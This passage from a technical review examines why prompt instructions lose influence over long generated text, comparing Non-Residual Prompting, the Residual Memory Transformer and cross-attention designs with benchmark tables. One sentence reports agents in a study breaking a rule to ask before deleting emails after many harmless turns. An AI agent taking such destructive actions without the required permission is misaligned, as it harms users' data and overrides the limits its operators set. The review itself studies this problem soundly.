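The theorem implies that two prompts followed by the same text must eventually give nearly the same probabilities for the next token, but it doesn't limit the total effect over a long text, because small differences can add up. If two prompts had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a different choice at each token, about 63% of 1,000-token texts would diverge somewhere, and everything after that point could differ.

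Xiang had Pythia-160m and Qwen2.5-0.5B continue freely from pairs of prompts, then used a simple classifier to predict which prompt had produced a short stretch of text from its word counts. After 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer distinguish prompts that differed in a detail, phrasing or genre. It could still distinguish prompts in different languages, with an accuracy of 84% for Pythia and 81% for Qwen, where chance is 50%. But when the same passage followed both prompts, the trace of the prompt's language faded about as fast as that of a one-word change. The language must therefore have survived in the free continuations mainly because the preceding text was already written in it.

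The effect did not always last, and between 4 and 11 of every 32 Qwen texts switched language, mostly to Chinese. The test covered only three hand-written scenes, and its word-counting classifier can easily recognise French but would miss a subtle effect on plot or tone.

Control may therefore last longer for instructions that show in every sentence. Each reply in French or in a cheerful tone gives the model a fresh example to continue from. A rule to ask before deleting emails doesn't show in the text until it applies, so the model depends on the original instruction. This could help explain why agents in one study broke such a rule after many harmless turns, and why another found that prohibitions weakened over a conversation while requirements to include something held. Neither study tested this explanation.

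### How a lapse can sustain itself

Generated text can preserve mistakes too. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each. In every turn, the user named a word and the model had to add its number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen proportion of errors. An answer counted as correct if the model had correctly updated its previous total, so an inherited wrong total did not count as a new mistake. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100.

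Even when the history contained no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length itself reduced accuracy. Using a larger model did not reduce the influence of past errors, but models that reason at length before answering were not affected by those errors.

In real conversations, the effect of earlier replies seems to be concentrated in a few places. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed 2,973 conversations with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna. The conversations revealed a task piece by piece, as in the study by Laban and colleagues. Replacing all of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" raised the average score by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 237 conversations that had gone badly, 64% had at least one reply whose replacement improved the outcome, although most replacements changed nothing. Some of these gains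 may have come just from regenerating the later replies.

In a control relevant to dilution, the researchers took a subset of 264 conversations and replaced the original replies with "Acknowledged", repeated to match their word count. Scores rose by 0.068, compared with 0.069 for the short version. The improvement therefore came from removing what the replies said, not from shortening the context. But the repeated word may have received less attention than ordinary text, so the control does not entirely rule out competition for attention.

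Other studies find that models can often answer well without much of their own earlier text. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) reports that deleting earlier replies improved the accuracy of all six video models tested, by 2.4 to 12.1 points. In the five open models, the gain remained when the researchers hid the replies but left the position numbers unchanged, so a shorter distance to the user's messages cannot explain it. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), models often answered about as well without their earlier replies, and in multi-turn maths they did better. These tests measured whether answers were correct. When the instruction sets a persona or style, deleting replies that followed it could remove examples that were helping the model keep to it.

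## How do two control modules present the signal anew at every step?

A prompt that stays in the text loses direct influence as more tokens follow it. To avoid this, Non-Residual Prompting (Carlsson et al., 2022) and the Residual Memory Transformer (Zhang et al., posted in 2023 and published in 2024) keep the control signal in a separate network, which supplies it again for every new token.

Both groups ran most of their tests on GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, and left its weights unchanged. OpenAI had not trained GPT-2 to follow instructions, so the scores reflect an earlier generation of models, but the designs do not depend on GPT-2.

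### Two streams in Non-Residual Prompting

Carlsson and colleagues wanted to combine the strengths of two older approaches. Methods that adjust the probabilities of candidate words can act at any point in a text, but the adjustment comes after the base model's computation, so the model cannot plan a sentence around it. A written prompt allows such planning, but its influence weakens with distance.

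The design starts with a copy of the base model, called the prompt model. It processes the instruction, such as "very happy", and produces keys and values for it at every layer. Because the copy initially has the same weights as the base model, these keys and values are already in a form the base model can use.

The base model then processes each new token twice:

1. In the textual stream, the token attends to itself and the earlier text, but not to the instruction. The software stores the resulting keys and values for later tokens.
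2. In the non-residual stream, the same token attends to the instruction as well as to itself and the stored keys and values of the earlier text. The model predicts the next token from this stream. Later tokens never attend to this stream's keys and values.

Suppose the text so far is "I love". In the textual stream, "love" attends to "I" and to itself. In the non-residual stream, it also attends to the instruction, "very happy", and the model might choose "sunshine" as the next word. When "sunshine" becomes the newest token, the stored states of "I" and "love" contain no trace of the instruction. The non-residual stream gets the instruction directly from the prompt model again.

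An instruction can therefore affect later steps only through the words the model has already chosen. This lets a user change the instruction partway through a text without the old one lingering in the hidden states. Carlsson and colleagues illustrate this lingering effect with two opposite instructions in one text, but do not settle how strong it is in large models.

The same separation also has a drawback, because earlier tokens can no longer relay the instruction to later ones. Apart from its effect on the words already chosen, the instruction's influence depends on how much the newest token attends to it.

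### Competition between instruction and text

The paper's formula for the next word is

$$P(w_{n+1}) = \mathrm{CLM}(w_n \mid KV_P,\; KV_T^{\,i<n})$$

where CLM is the base model, $w_n$ is the newest token, $KV_P$ stands for the keys and values of the instruction, and $KV_T^{\,i<n}$ stands for those of the earlier text. Both sets go into the base model's ordinary attention layers, where each head has one softmax. The formula contains no step that normalises the two sets separately. Instruction and text therefore probably share a joint softmax, although this is an inference from the formula and not something that Carlsson and colleagues state.

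If the inference is right, supplying the instruction again at every step does not prevent attention dilution. With attention spread evenly across all tokens, a 100-token instruction would get 91% of it after 10 tokens of text and 61% after 65. The training instructions were fairly long because each opened with three worked examples, and that length would have reduced the dilution in short texts.

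### The position-invariant shift

An instruction should work equally well at the start of a text and 100 words later. GPT-2 makes this difficult because it adds a learned vector for each position number to the token at that position, and small changes in the numbering can break the model. Carlsson and colleagues had GPT-2 Large continue the sentence "Emily was out walking in the park". When the numbering started at 0, as it normally does, the continuation made sense. When it started at 1, the model repeated "was", and when it started at 8, the model wrote only commas.

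This ruled out the obvious solution of renumbering the instruction at every step to keep it close to the newest word. The method instead uses a fixed, trained correction called the position-invariant shift. The shift has one number for each entry of the key and value vectors at every layer, and the software adds the same numbers to the keys and values of every instruction token. GPT-2 Large has 36 layers, with key and value vectors of 1,280 entries each, so the shift has about 92,000 numbers, a tiny fraction of the model's size.

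The form of the shift limits what it can do. If *c* is the part added to an instruction token's key $k_j$, the logit for a query *q* becomes

$$\frac{q\cdot(k_j+c)}{\sqrt d}=\frac{q\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d}+\frac{q\cdot c}{\sqrt d}$$

The last term is the same for every token of the instruction, so for a given query the shift can only raise or lower the attention that the whole instruction gets relative to the text. It cannot change how that attention is divided among the instruction's tokens.

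That could counter dilution. In GPT-2, the query carries information about the token's position, so the last term can be larger for the 100th token than for the 10th. Training could in principle make the term grow by about 0.7 each time the length doubles, which would keep the instruction's share of attention constant. The design does not guarantee this, and the published tests do not measure attention.

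### Training the prompt model

Training has four phases, and the base model's weights stay fixed in all of them:

1. The researchers copy the base model to create the prompt model.
2. They train the prompt model on single Wikipedia sentences of 5 to 32 tokens. For each sentence, a program picks between three and six words, leaving out very common ones such as "the", and writes an instruction that asks for those words and for a sentence of the same length. The base model then has to predict the original sentence with the help of the instruction.
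3. They freeze the prompt model and train only the shift. The training texts are now sequences of sentences with up to 128 tokens in total, and each sentence has its own instruction.
4. They can then fine-tune the prompt model for another task. They remove the shift during this phase and put it back afterwards, so the new task needs only single-sentence examples.

Carlsson and colleagues would have preferred to train the prompt model on longer texts instead of using the shift, but they lacked the computing resources. Their pre-training therefore included no text longer than 128 tokens.

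### The Residual Memory Transformer

The Residual Memory Transformer never inserts the instruction into the base model. It is a small encoder-decoder network that runs beside the base model and changes only the final prediction. Zhang and colleagues describe four steps:

1. The base model processes the text so far without any instruction. This gives an ordinary prediction for the next token and a final hidden state for every token of the text.
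2. The control encoder processes the instruction, for example "Continue to write a sentence, and include [drink, sit, table, wine]". The result is a set of vectors called the control memory.
3. The decoder processes the text so far, using both the control memory and the base model's hidden states, and makes its own prediction for the next token.
4. The software adds the two predictions together and chooses the next token from the sum.

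In most tests, the encoder and the decoder had three blocks each. Every decoder block contains three attention layers, followed by a feed-forward network:

- **Causal self-attention** lets each token attend to the text up to that point, as in any decoder.
- **Causal CLM attention** takes its queries from the layer before, but its keys and values come from the base model's final hidden states. The small decoder can thus use what the much larger model has already worked out about the text.
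- **Cross control attention** takes its keys and values from the control memory. It has a separate softmax.

Suppose the text so far is "The man is sitting on a". The base model might favour "bench" or "chair". The decoder has the same text plus the words the sentence must contain, so it can favour "table". At the next step, both networks process the longer text, and the decoder attends to the full instruction again.

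The paper's introduction says that the final addition combines logits, but its formula adds the probabilities produced by softmax. The choice affects how strongly the module can steer. Suppose the base model gives "awful" a probability of 0.6 and "lovely" 0.4, and the control module, set to positive, gives them 0.01 and 0.99.

| Method of addition | "awful" | "lovely" |
|---|---|---|
| Adding probabilities, then halving the sum | 30.5% | 69.5% |
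| Adding logits | 1.5% | 98.5% |

Adding the probabilities leaves "awful" with at least 30%, whatever the module predicts, because the base model always supplies half of the total. Adding the logits instead has the same effect as multiplying the probabilities, so the module can almost rule a word out. Neither method has a term that shrinks as the text gets longer.

### Training and ablations

Zhang and colleagues first trained the module to repair damaged sentences. They took 4 million sentences from Wikipedia and damaged each in one of four ways: masking some words, deleting some, replacing whole stretches with a single mask, or moving the beginning to the end. The encoder received the damaged sentence as if it were an instruction, and the decoder had to reproduce the original. For example, if the encoder receives "The xxx sleeps on the xxx", the decoder should write "The dog sleeps on the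 sofa". Masking accounted for half of the examples and worked nearly as well by itself. A module trained only on masked sentences later included 92.2% of required words, compared with 93.9% for one trained on all four kinds of damage.

The researchers then fine-tuned the module for each task. For word inclusion, they extracted three to five nouns and verbs from a sentence and trained the module to help the base model write that sentence. For sentiment, they used a training method from DisCup, an earlier system in which a sentiment classifier decides which candidate words the model should favour or avoid. Training changed only the module and did not trace errors back through the base model, which saved time and memory.

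In ablation tests, the researchers left out one part of the system at a time and measured coverage, the percentage of required words that appear in the text:

| Version | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Full module | 93.8% |
| Without causal self-attention | 73.2% |
| Without causal CLM attention | 75.1% |
| Without pre-training | 74.5% |

Each omission lowered the module's score by about 20 points, to near the 70.9% that GPT-2 Large scored with a written prompt. None of the tests replaced cross-attention with another way of reading the instruction.

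Zhang and colleagues also tested the module with two other sizes of GPT-2, as well as GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and Llama 2 (7 billion). Three blocks were enough for high coverage with each model.

### The argument about distance bias

Zhang and colleagues argue that their design removes distance bias because cross-attention lets every token of the text attend directly to the encoded instruction, wherever the token stands. Non-Residual Prompting still uses causal attention, which they call "distance-aware", so they say the bias "seems inherently difficult to fully overcome". They present this as an intuition and offer no proof.

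The argument as stated is about position, which the position-invariant shift is designed to handle. Competition for attention is the more serious difference between the two modules. If Non-Residual Prompting uses a joint softmax, a longer text can take attention away from the instruction even when the shift works perfectly, which cannot happen in the Residual Memory Transformer's cross-attention layers.

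Carlsson and colleagues had also compared the speed of their design with that of cross-attention. A traditional decoder has to wait for the encoder to finish, while their prompt model and base model can run their layers in parallel. They estimated that this could in theory double the speed. In practice, the gain would mostly apply to the first word of each sentence, since the prompt model's output can be reused for the rest.

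### CommonGen and C2GEN

Both groups tested their designs mainly on word inclusion. CommonGen, a dataset from 2020, gives a model a few everyday words taken from image captions, such as "drink", "sit", "table" and "wine". The model has to write a sensible sentence that contains all of them. Any form of a word counts, so "drinking" satisfies "drink".

CommonGen has no preceding text, so Carlsson and colleagues created C2GEN, a version that does. They paid native English speakers to write three sentences of context for each set of words, so that the words would fit naturally into a fourth. These contexts average 44 words. In one example, a girl called Jane signs her father up to visit her class in career week, and he arrives in his work gear. The next sentence has to contain "duty", "fireman", "firetruck", "front" and "talk".

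C2GEN's items also have fewer words on average than CommonGen's, 4.0 compared with 4.5. CommonGen's test set has four or five words per item. The researchers thought this needlessly hard, so they removed some words for C2GEN, leaving a third of its items with three words, a third with four and a third with five. This should make C2GEN slightly easier, apart from its contexts.

The table shows coverage when each method wrote a single sentence.

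| Method | CommonGen (no context) | C2GEN (with context) | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large with a written prompt | 70.9% | 56.6% | 14.3 |
| Non-Residual Prompting | 93.0% | 81.0% | 12.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo with a written prompt | 90.2% | 82.2% | 8.0 |
| Residual Memory Transformer | 93.1% | 91.8% | 1.3 |

Without context, the two modules performed almost identically, and both did far better than the written prompt on the same base model. They also slightly outperformed GPT-3.5-turbo, the much larger model then behind ChatGPT. Two specialised systems scored higher on CommonGen, POINTER with 98.0% and KG-BART with 97.2%, but neither could take context into account.

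With context, the Residual Memory Transformer lost much less than the others, though this alone does not show that cross-attention was the reason. The scores also come from different experiments. Zhang and colleagues could not get the published version of Non-Residual Prompting to work well on C2GEN, so they copied the 81.0% from the original publication. GPT-3.5-turbo's CommonGen score comes from a sample of 500 items.

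Zhang and colleagues also trained the Residual Memory Transformer separately for the two tests. For CommonGen, they used 158,343 examples of up to 32 tokens, some from CommonGen's own training set. For C2GEN, they used 132,170 examples of up to 128 tokens with contexts. In the C2GEN test, their template also put the context in the instruction, after the list of required words.

### Results for 32-token texts

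Carlsson and colleagues ran a second version of both tests in which each method had to write exactly 32 tokens, whether or not it had finished a sentence.

| Method | CommonGen | C2GEN |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large with a written prompt | 72.2% | 57.0% |
| Non-Residual Prompting | 98.4% | 96.9% |
| Non-Residual Prompting without the shift | 95.6% | 6.2% |

Non-Residual Prompting lost only 1.5 points in the 32-token test when a context came first, compared with 12 when it wrote single sentences. Part of the larger loss may therefore come from shorter sentences rather than a weaker instruction. Its single sentences averaged 20.3 in length on CommonGen but 15.5 on C2GEN, which left less room for the required words. In the 32-token test, the instruction stayed active until all the words had appeared, so the model could place a missing word in a second sentence.

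Allowing longer output hardly helped GPT-2 Large with a written prompt. Carlsson and colleagues conclude that the instruction quickly loses its effect on the model. But the examples in their prompt were single sentences, so the model may have continued as if the task were complete after the first one.

Removing the shift made little difference without a context, but with one, coverage fell to 6.2%. GPT-2 Large included 4.6% of the words when given the context and no instruction, so the method had lost almost all control. Its texts were also no longer normal English, and their perplexity rose from 10 to almost 40,000. The prompt model had trained only on single sentences, and its output evidently disrupted the base model at later positions. Unfamiliar positions caused this sudden breakdown, which differs from the gradual fading of a prompt.

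Both modules could also control sentence length. On CommonGen's validation set, Non-Residual Prompting produced sentences that were on average less than one word too long. A request for 6 words produced "The wine-drinkers sit on the table." Individual sentences could miss by more, and one request for 20 words produced 25. For the Residual Memory Transformer, the average error and the standard deviation were both within one token.

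### Human ratings of the sentences

A sentence can contain every required word and still be strange. For example, when the Residual Memory Transformer had to include "enjoy", "friend" and "knit" after a passage about friendship, it wrote that friendship "is best knit between two close friends".

Zhang and colleagues had three people rate 25 sentences per method on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Method | CommonGen: common sense | CommonGen: fluency | C2GEN: common sense | C2GEN: fit with context | C2GEN: fluency |
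|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large with a written prompt | 6.3 | 7.5 | – | – | – |
| Non-Residual Prompting | 6.1 | 7.0 | – | – | – |
| Residual Memory Transformer | 6.5 | 6.7 | 7.1 | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo with a written prompt | 7.9 | 8.2 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 8.8 |

The Residual Memory Transformer had the lowest fluency of the four on CommonGen. On C2GEN it included more of the required words than GPT-3.5-turbo and matched the context about as well, but its sentences were clearly less fluent and less sensible. Zhang and colleagues expect that a larger base model would improve text quality, but they did not have people rate the larger models' text. With only 25 sentences per method, small differences in the table mean little.

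Carlsson and colleagues had five people rate each of 100 texts per method. For single sentences on C2GEN, Non-Residual Prompting scored lower than GPT-2 Large with a written prompt for common sense (81.1 against 88.0 out of 100), but higher for fitting the context (81.2 against 74.3). They suggest that GPT-2 wrote more sensible sentences because it gave less weight to the required words. The raters often disagreed, with a score of only 0.115 on a standard measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

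### Sentiment control

Zhang and colleagues also tested sentiment, with the instructions "The sentiment: positive" and "The sentiment: negative". The models wrote 20 continuations for each of 5,000 neutral, 2,500 positive and 2,500 negative openings. The hardest cases were those where the opening conflicted with the instruction, such as a positive continuation of "The real problem, though, is that we don".

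The table gives the percentage of continuations that a classifier labelled with the requested sentiment. DExperts steers the base model with two other language models, one trained on positive text and one on negative text. DisCup uses trained prompts. During training, the broad version of the Residual Memory Transformer learned to choose among the base model's 90 most likely next words, while the narrow version learned to choose among the most likely words that together make up 95% of the probability.

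| Method | Positive, after neutral opening | Positive, after negative opening | Negative, after neutral opening | Negative, after positive opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DExperts | 94.5 | 36.4 | 96.2 | 64.0 |
| DisCup | 94.2 | 60.4 | 91.4 | 62.8 |
| Residual Memory Transformer, broad | 97.6 | 67.2 | 95.9 | 77.2 |
| Residual Memory Transformer, narrow | 94.5 | 42.6 | 92.7 | 56.4 |

The broad version had its largest advantage when the opening conflicted with the instruction. It uses the same training objective as DisCup, so comparing the two comes closest to separating the module's effect from the effect of its training. The narrow version controlled sentiment less well but wrote more predictable text, with a perplexity of 17 to 19 compared with 46 to 49.

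Human raters agreed that the broad version matched the requested sentiment best, scoring it 7.8 out of 10, compared with 6.3 for DisCup and 6.2 for DExperts. DExperts was slightly ahead on fluency (7.1 against 7.0) and on staying on the opening's topic (7.4 against 7.2). Zhang and colleagues suspect that training with a classifier sometimes makes control too strong, which causes abrupt turns in the text.

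The sample continuations in the paper are about a sentence long, so these results provide little evidence about control over distance. They also depend on a single classifier. Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, generated new texts with 12 control systems and averaged the results of three classifiers. On neutral openings, DisCup scored 92.18%, close to the 94.31% in its original paper. DExperts fell from 95.4% to 50.53%, about what a system with no control would score with two possible sentiments. A drop this large may reflect a problem in running the system as well as a difference between classifiers.

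Lorandi and Belz could compare eight of their scores with the originally published ones, and the two sets were only weakly correlated. They did not test either control module, so it is unknown whether they would have reproduced the Residual Memory Transformer's 97.6%.

### Speed, size and training cost

The Residual Memory Transformer was considerably cheaper to run and to train, according to Zhang and colleagues:

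| | Non-Residual Prompting | Residual Memory Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Time to write 20 tokens | 2.93 seconds | 0.88 seconds |
| Size of the added network | About the same as the base model | About 16% of the base model |
| Training time | About 400 GPU-hours | About 30 GPU-hours for pre-training |

GPT-2 Large alone took 0.78 seconds for 20 tokens, and the Residual Memory Transformer added about 13% to that. Non-Residual Prompting took almost four times as long as the base model, partly because its design requires the base model to process every new token in two streams.

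Measured speeds depend heavily on the set-up. In the same test, DExperts took 2.54 seconds and DisCup 0.94, but when Lorandi and Belz timed the two systems, DExperts was faster, at 0.19 seconds per text against 0.5 for DisCup. The training times are not strictly comparable either, because the two groups used different graphics processors and the 30 hours do not include fine-tuning.

### What became of the two designs

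Neither design seems to have come into wide use. Researchers mostly cite them as related work. In their survey, Zhang et al. called Non-Residual Prompting versatile and promising as a unified method of control. That survey has the same lead author as the Residual Memory Transformer paper. A later survey, *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (2024), lists the Residual Memory Transformer among its references. *LaPA²* cites both designs but counters fading prompts by adjusting the attention on an ordinary prefix, which needs no extra network.

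Both modules also appear to have seen limited use. One citation index lists 29 citations for the paper by Carlsson and colleagues and 2 for the one by Zhang and colleagues, although such counts are often incomplete. Hugging Face has a public download page for the Non-Residual Prompting prompt model, *GPT2 Large*, which at one point showed a single download in the previous month.

Practical obstacles may have contributed. Both modules need access to the base model's internals, since Non-Residual Prompting adds keys and values at every layer and the Residual Memory Transformer reads the final hidden states. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the Residual Memory Transformer difficult to use with commercial models such as GPT-4. Each module also needs training for its particular base model, while a written prompt needs none. As models became better at following written instructions,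 there was less reason to train a module for short texts.

Later work also corrects a frozen model's predictions from outside, though there is no sign that the idea came from these two papers. *Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models* (2025) trains a small network to reweight a larger model's logits at every step, and includes CommonGen among its tests. This approach needs the larger model's logits but not its hidden states. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) presents ResMem, a network that stores outside knowledge and produces its own logits alongside a frozen model. ResMem takes a hidden state from the base model's last block and processes each position separately, with no attention layers. It influences the output in the same way as the Residual Memory Transformer, but it has no encoded instruction and so does not use cross-attention.

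## Does cross-attention remove the distance effect?

Cross-attention with a separate softmax removes one cause of fading, because new text cannot take attention away from the control signal. Control can still weaken for other reasons, and the main tests of cross-attention for control cover only a sentence or two of text.

### What a separate softmax guarantees

The keys and values in a cross-attention head all come from the control signal, so the generated text affects the head's output only through the query. Two tokens with the same query get the same output, even if one is the 10th token of the text and the other is the 10,000th.

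A separate softmax over the control tokens also cancels some distance penalties. As the text grows, a linear bias lowers the logits of all the control tokens by the same amount, so their shares of attention do not change. Rotary encoding changes each logit by a different amount, so its effect does not cancel, but it can only move attention from one control token to another.

The control tokens still compete for attention. To write a sentence containing "drink", "sit", "table" and "wine", the model needs to attend to a word it hasn't used yet. If the query keeps selecting "drink" after the model has written it, "table" gets little attention, even though the attention shares still add up to one. The query is computed from the text's hidden states, so a text longer than any in training could produce queries that select the wrong word.

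The layer adds the head's output to a hidden state that carries everything else the model has computed about the text, so the output must also be large enough relative to that state to have an effect. If the output has a length of 1 and the hidden state's length grows from 10 to 20, the output's relative size falls from 1/10 to 1/20. The output can be close to zero if the control tokens' value vectors point in opposite directions and cancel.

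The text can outweigh even a steady control signal. Suppose a control module adds its logits to those of the base model and favours "lovely" over "awful" by 3 at every step. If the base model favours "awful" by 2 after one gloomy sentence, "lovely" has a 73% chance between the two words. After a page of gloomy text, the base model might favour "awful" by 5, and the chance of "lovely" would drop to 12%. Control would have weakened with length even though the module's contribution had stayed the same.

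### Sensitivity to the source

In *Decoder-Only or Encoder-Decoder?*, Fu, Lam and colleagues mathematically compare joint and separate attention in tasks that turn a source text into a target text, such as translation. They call the dilution of attention to the source the "attention degeneration problem."

They define sensitivity as the amount by which a layer's output $z_i$ at step *i* can change when a source vector $x_j$ changes slightly. Formally, it is the norm of the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives. Their expression for the Jacobian simplifies to

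$$\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_j}=p_{ij}\,W^\top\!\left[I+\frac{(x_j-\bar x_i)(A y_i)^\top}{\sqrt d}\right]$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the share of attention on the source token, $\bar x_i$ is the attention-weighted average of all the vectors the head attends to, and $y_i$ is the vector from which the query is computed. *W* and *A* are weight matrices, and *I* is the identity matrix.

The attention share multiplies everything else. As long as the vectors are bounded, sensitivity is therefore at most some constant *C* times the share. With *N* source tokens and *i* target tokens, an even split gives each source token a share of 1/*N* under a separate softmax and 1/(*N* + *i*) under a joint one. Fu and colleagues derive two upper bounds from this, each of which holds with probability at least 1 − δ²:

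$$\text{separate: } C\left(\frac1N+\sqrt{\ln\frac1\delta}\right)\qquad \text{joint: } C\left(\frac1{N+i}+\sqrt{\ln\frac1\delta}\right)$$

They conclude that the output of separate attention is more likely to depend on the source, and that this advantage grows as the target gets longer.

The bounds are too loose to support this. The square-root term does not depend on length, and it is much larger than the term that does. For a bound that holds 95% of the time, the square root is 1.22. An attention share cannot exceed 1, so sensitivity can never exceed *C* anyway, and both bounds are above *C*.

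The square root is 0.59 even for a bound that holds only half the time. With 20 source tokens and 492 target tokens, the bounds are 0.64*C* for separate attention and 0.59*C* for joint attention, although the average shares are 0.05 and 0.002. The same assumptions also imply that average sensitivity is at most *C*/*N* for separate attention and *C*/(*N* + *i*) for joint attention, a simpler and more useful result. It still assumes that every token gets the same attention on average, which is not true of real heads.

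If an upper bound falls to zero, the influence must disappear. Xiang's theorem uses this to prove that a prompt eventually loses its influence on a decoder-only model. But an upper bound that stays level shows only that the influence could last. Proving that it does would take a positive lower bound, which the architecture doesn't guarantee, because training could set the value weights to zero. The analysis also covers only one layer, so it leaves out relay.

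### Partial attention

Fu and colleagues' remedy adds a second attention step to each layer of a decoder-only model. The first step is ordinary joint attention over the source and the target. The second, called partial attention, uses a separate softmax and lets every token attend only to the source. Their full system, PALM, also lets source tokens attend to each other in both directions, restarts the position numbers where the target begins, and marks each token as source or target.

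They trained small six-layer models on 13 translation directions. The table shows average BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | BLEU | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder-only | 30.45 | 29.3 million |
| Decoder-only, source attention in both directions | 31.43 | 29.3 million |
| Decoder-only with partial attention | 31.57 | 35.6 million |
| PALM | 31.91 | 35.6 million |
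| Encoder-decoder | 31.86 | 47.1 million |

Partial attention closed 79% of the gap between the decoder-only model and the encoder-decoder. But letting the source tokens attend in both directions closed 70% of the gap, with no extra parameters and with the joint softmax still in place. Much of the encoder-decoder's advantage may therefore come from how it processes the source rather than from protecting the source against competition for attention.

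Tests at different positions in the output give more direct evidence about distance. When Fu and colleagues slightly disturbed a source vector, the effect on the attention output shrank from step to step in the decoder-only model but not in the encoder-decoder. They also estimated the share of the output that had no basis in the source, which stayed between about 5% and 7% for every model. The decoder-only model had the highest rate, especially after position 50, and adding partial attention lowered it. Its word precision was slightly higher than the encoder-decoder's early in the output and lower later.

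These results suggest that separate attention helps later in a text. However, the differences are small, and the translations had an average length of only about 22, so probably few of them reached position 50. Partial attention also increased the number of parameters by 22%, which may account for some of the improvement.

Fu and colleagues' data-to-text tasks are closer to control, because the output has to express a given set of facts. The plain decoder-only model beat the encoder-decoder on 12 of 15 scores across three datasets. Fu and colleagues credit its training, which also required it to predict the source. Without that requirement, it fell behind the encoder-decoder on most scores for one dataset but stayed ahead on most for another, a dataset of restaurant descriptions. PALM beat both models on 14 of the 15 scores. Separate access to the source seems to have helped, but a joint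 softmax did little harm at these lengths.

### The evidence for the Residual Memory Transformer

The Residual Memory Transformer included almost as many required words after a three-sentence context as without one. Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that "the control ability will not degrade with the context length". But they tested only these two conditions, and no context longer than three sentences.

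The module was also fine-tuned specifically for the with-context task, on examples with three to five required words, as in the test. GPT-3.5-turbo had no such training. Its prompt also limited the sentence to 15 words, which left less room for the required words, while the module's score comes from a version with no length limit. The module's smaller loss may therefore reflect the fine-tuning and longer sentences as well as the architecture.

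The test did not isolate the required words from the context, because the context was part of the instruction and the cross-attention softmax covered both. With four required words, the instruction without context has about 11 words, so the required words make up 36% of it. Adding a context of average length, 44 words, reduces that to 7%. If attention were spread evenly, the required words would lose four-fifths of their share, yet coverage barely changed. The module must have learned to favour the right tokens despite competition from the context. This reflects well on the training, but the result cannot show the benefit of having no competition.

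The ablations do not fill this gap, because none of them removed the cross-attention or gave it a joint softmax. Every ablated version kept a separate softmax over the instruction but did little better than a written prompt, so permanent access to the instruction was not enough for good control.

The word-inclusion tests varied output length only slightly. Coverage barely changed, from 93.9% when the requested length was 15 to 93.7% at 18 and 93.8% at 20, but this range is too narrow to show the kind of decline other researchers found over hundreds of tokens. Longer sentences also leave more room for the required words, which could hide a small decline.

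Zhang and colleagues' best reply is that their argument rests on the architecture as well as this test. Each new token can "equally query" the encoded instruction, and no term in the cross-attention formula grows with the text, so they don't need a long experiment to show that the text cannot crowd out the instruction. Fine-tuning is also a legitimate part of the method, since anyone using the module would train it for the intended task. In the sentiment test, the module also beat DisCup's trained prompts when the opening had the wrong sentiment.

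This reply shows that the decoder can access the instruction, but not that its queries keep selecting the right part after 1,000 tokens, or that its predictions can still overcome those of the base model. The comparison with DisCup suggests that the module can resist an opening that conflicts with the instruction, but only over about a sentence.

The claim of equal access also needs qualifying because the module's decoder uses GPT-2's position embeddings. Its queries can therefore carry information about position, and training could make the module attend differently at different points in a text. In the versions for GPT-J and Llama 2, Zhang and colleagues applied rotary encoding to the attention over the text but not to the cross-attention. Distance therefore has no direct effect on the cross-attention logits, although the queries can still change as the text grows.

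### Omissions despite cross-attention

Encoder-decoder models sometimes leave out content that they are attending to. Juraska and Walker (2021), in *Attention Is Indeed All You Need*, fine-tuned the encoder-decoder models T5 and BART to turn lists of facts, such as a video game's genre and platform, into sentences. Each fact is called a slot, and the slot error rate is the percentage of slots that the output misses, repeats or gets wrong.

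In one example, the input listed Xbox as a platform. The smallest T5 attended to "Xbox" at two points where the word would have fitted, but left it out both times. It attended to "Xbox" again just before ending its question, but still assigned a higher probability to stopping than to adding the missing fact.

Other errors came from attending to the wrong part of a slot. For yes-or-no facts, the models often attended to the name of the slot, such as "has Linux release", and paid little attention to the answer. One output described the game RollerCoaster Tycoon as unavailable on Steam, Linux or Mac, although the input listed a Linux release.

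Juraska and Walker used these attention patterns to reduce errors in the output. The lowest layer tends to attend to the input word that the model has just written, while higher layers tend to attend to what it may write next. Their method infers from these patterns which slots each of ten generated candidates has covered, then chooses the candidate with the fewest apparent errors. For the smallest T5, this cut the error rate from 0.95% to 0.49% on video games and from 2.85% to 0.04% on restaurants.

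A better sentence was therefore often among the candidates, but the usual selection by probability missed it. The low error rates also show that a trained encoder-decoder can be very reliable in short outputs. The study does not report errors by position, so it cannot show whether omissions become more common as a text gets longer.

### A control code among other encoder tokens

A separate softmax protects the control signal only from tokens outside that softmax. Encoders often process other material too, which competes with the control signal. In *Attention Biasing and Context Augmentation for Zero-Shot Control of Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2022), Hazarika, Namazifar and Hakkani-Tür tested this kind of control on BART-base, a small model they had trained to reply in conversations. Its encoder received the last five turns and a relevant fact, 163 tokens in total.

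To make the model ask more questions, the researchers encoded 1,000 sample questions, averaged the results into a control code and placed it before the encoded conversation. They did not train the model to use the code. In a second version, they also multiplied the code's attention weights by five during the first six steps of each reply, then rescaled all the weights to sum to one. If the code started with 10% of the attention, this would raise its share to 36%.

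| Version | Replies containing a question | Average positive-sentiment score |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 29.1% | 0.561 |
| Control code alone | 29.3% | 0.551 |
| Control code with extra attention | 35.2% | 0.619 |

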